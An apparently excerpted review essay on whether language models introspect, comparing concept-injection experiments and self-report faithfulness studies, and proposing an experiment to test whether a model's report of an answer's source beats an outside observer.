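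The question resembles a source report because it is about where a word came from, and the word appears in the model's own turn whether or not the model generated it. To answer, the model has to determine whether the word fits what it was about to write. Lindsey concludes that it uses its earlier activations to do this. As in the cache transplants, changing only the internal state changes the report.

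This experiment has similar limits. A reader who found "bread" in an unrelated conversation would also call it an accident, so the model's ordinary answer doesn't require privileged access. After the injection, the model wrongly claims as its own a word that the researcher placed there, while the reader would still correctly call it an accident. The result is good evidence that the model's report depends on an internal state, but it doesn't show that the model has an advantage over an observer.

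This kind of check might not help much with user suggestions, either. If a user proposes Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model's state just before it answers already reflects the proposal. "Sydney" may then fit what the model was about to write, even if the model would never have written it without the suggestion.

### How often models notice an injected concept

In his best-known experiment, Lindsey asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. To inject one, he records the model's activations when someone asks about a word, subtracts the average for other words, and adds the difference to the model's activations while it answers. A trial succeeds only if the model says it notices something before it names the concept, and then names it correctly.

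Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections could make it ramble about the concept or write garbled text. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injection.

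Lindsey's definition of introspection is stricter than the causal account. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written, so the temperature example wouldn't qualify. The model must also represent the state as one of its own, so a state that only makes the model more likely to say a particular word isn't enough. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence of such a representation.

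Singh and colleagues treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. Their reason is that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. Its reports would be accurate, and no outsider reading the text could match that accuracy, but few people would say the program was monitoring itself.

Lindsey's test can't distinguish a model that detects injections from one that detects anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also often classified these prompts as injected thoughts.

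This mistake is partly excusable, because the models could answer only that there was or wasn't an injected thought, and an instruction to be obsessed does change what a model is inclined to write about. The researchers therefore added another option for manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had also largely reproduced the original result, failed this version too.

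Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, because only Anthropic can inject concepts into them, and they don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection. They also distinguish introspection from the ability to identify sources. A system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where the content came from, or use some simple signature to tell inputs from injections without monitoring itself. If Singh and colleagues are right, an accurate source report wouldn't prove introspection in their sense, and a wrong one wouldn't rule it out. Their result still matters here, because a source report has to distinguish text in the prompt from other influences, and the models they tested failed to do this.

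### Noticing something without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two very large open models, with 821 concepts. The rates depended on the layer where they injected the concept.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
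| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models' wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but mostly guess at what it is.

In a further test, the injected word appeared in the model's earlier reply, where the model could read it. At the layer where this helped Qwen most, its rate of naming the concept correctly rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest gain in detection was smaller, from 22.7% to 34.1%. The models seem to have used the visible word as a clue to the concept, as an outside reader would. They still never reported an injection when the word appeared without one, so the odd text alone wasn't enough to make them report it.

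Other controls were less reassuring. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had itself. Even at one of the better layers, injections led it to agree 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands. It detected injected thoughts more often than this, so Lederman and Mahowald still believe that part of the effect is real. They regard a vague sense of anomaly as a form of introspection, and compare their view to a theory that people notice something about their own minds and then invent the details.

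A source report has to get the details right, such as whether an answer came from a search result or a user's suggestion. A model can't distinguish the two just by sensing that something is unusual. It may not even sense that, because a user's suggestion is ordinary in a prompt.

In reply, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports the more optimistic view. It reports that models detect injected concepts across varied prompts without false alarms, and that they do so through computation spread over many components rather than a single simple shortcut. Removing the internal directions associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50%, and adding a trained vector improved it by about 75%, so ordinary prompts may understate what models can do. The paper also cites Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts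 that weren't in the training data.

A complex mechanism can still be an anomaly detector, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* itself describes the process as anomaly detection. Singh and colleagues also caution that training may give a model a new mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. But the training results weaken any claim that models can't name what someone has injected. Similarly, training made models' source reports much more accurate without showing what had improved inside the models.

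### Do deciding and reporting share a cause?

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, look for introspection in how a model computes its report. They call a report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process that produced the behaviour. Introspection requires both. They call a model a correct confabulator if its report is faithful but not grounded.

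In an extension of the random-weights experiments by Plunkett and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was trained to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters but was never trained to report the weights. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

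The researchers then trained small sets of added weights, each for one new character, on top of the early and the late version of the model. This gave them 32 pairs that chose almost equally well but differed in how faithfully they reported. For each, they estimated how much every part of the added weights mattered for choosing, written as a vector $a_c$, and for reporting, written as $a_r$. They compared the two with

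$$
\text{similarity} = \frac{a_c \cdot a_r}{\lVert a_c \rVert\,\lVert a_r \rVert}
$$

A value of 1 means that the same parts matter in the same proportions, and 0 means no overall relation. The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. The researchers also kept only the added weights that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour remained. The unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many of these weights as the faithful models to recover the same amount of behaviour.

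This is better evidence of a link between deciding and reporting than accuracy alone would be. But every faithful model was built on the late version and every unfaithful one on the early version, so longer training could explain some of the difference. The scores also overlap too much to classify a single model, and Atkinson and colleagues say that a low score is only weak evidence against a faithful report.

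Nobody seems to have applied this measure to source reports. It would test whether the parts of the model that lead it to take an answer from a document also lead it to output "context". Afendulev and colleagues found slight evidence of this, as the same directions changed both the report and the source of the answer. A shared cause would largely satisfy the causal account, but the privileged-access account would still require a comparison with an observer.

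### An experiment that could decide the matter

The comparison should use answers that agree with the user's suggestion, where the matching rule doesn't help, and label them using the removal test. The model would report whether its answer depended on the suggestion. A second model would read the same transcript without the report and predict whether the answer depended on the suggestion.

The models that Zhou and colleagues trained did well above chance on such answers, but a second model might too. It could guess that an eight-billion-parameter model learned the capital of France in training but probably didn't learn which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*. For a fair comparison, the second model should be about as capable as the first and train on as many of the first model's labelled answers, as in the self-prediction experiments by Binder and colleagues. The second model shouldn't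 be an exact copy of the first, because a copy would recompute the same internal state.

| Result on agreeing answers | What follows |
|---|---|
| The model beats the second model | Evidence of privileged access |
| Both beat 0.50 by the same amount | The report is useful, but an outsider could supply it |
| The second model does better | A separate checker would serve users better than the report |
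| Neither beats 0.50 | The report adds nothing for these answers |

The test would need more than the 105 trivia questions in Zhou and colleagues' main evaluation. With 500 influential and 500 non-influential answers, and scores around 0.75, the difference between the two models would have a standard error of roughly 0.02, so a real gap of 0.05 would usually be detectable.

A stricter version would make the outsider's task impossible. A researcher could take two copies of a model and teach each a different list of obscure facts. Both copies would then answer a question from the first list after a user suggested the correct answer. If they gave the same reply, the transcripts would be identical up to the source report, but the copy that had learned the fact should write "none" and the other should credit the user.

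An observer who didn't know which copy had written which transcript would have to give both the same label and would be right about exactly one, for a balanced accuracy of 0.50 by design. If the copies did better, their reports would have to depend on what each had learned, which no reader could see in the transcript. Testing questions from both lists would rule out the explanation that one copy was simply more inclined to credit users.

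Success on this test would be strong evidence of privileged access and of the causal link that Comșa and Shanahan require. It wouldn't satisfy Singh and colleagues, because a model might turn a weak memory into the words "your suggested answer" without representing its own reliance on the user. But a user who wants to know whether the model's agreement is independent confirmation could still rely on the report.
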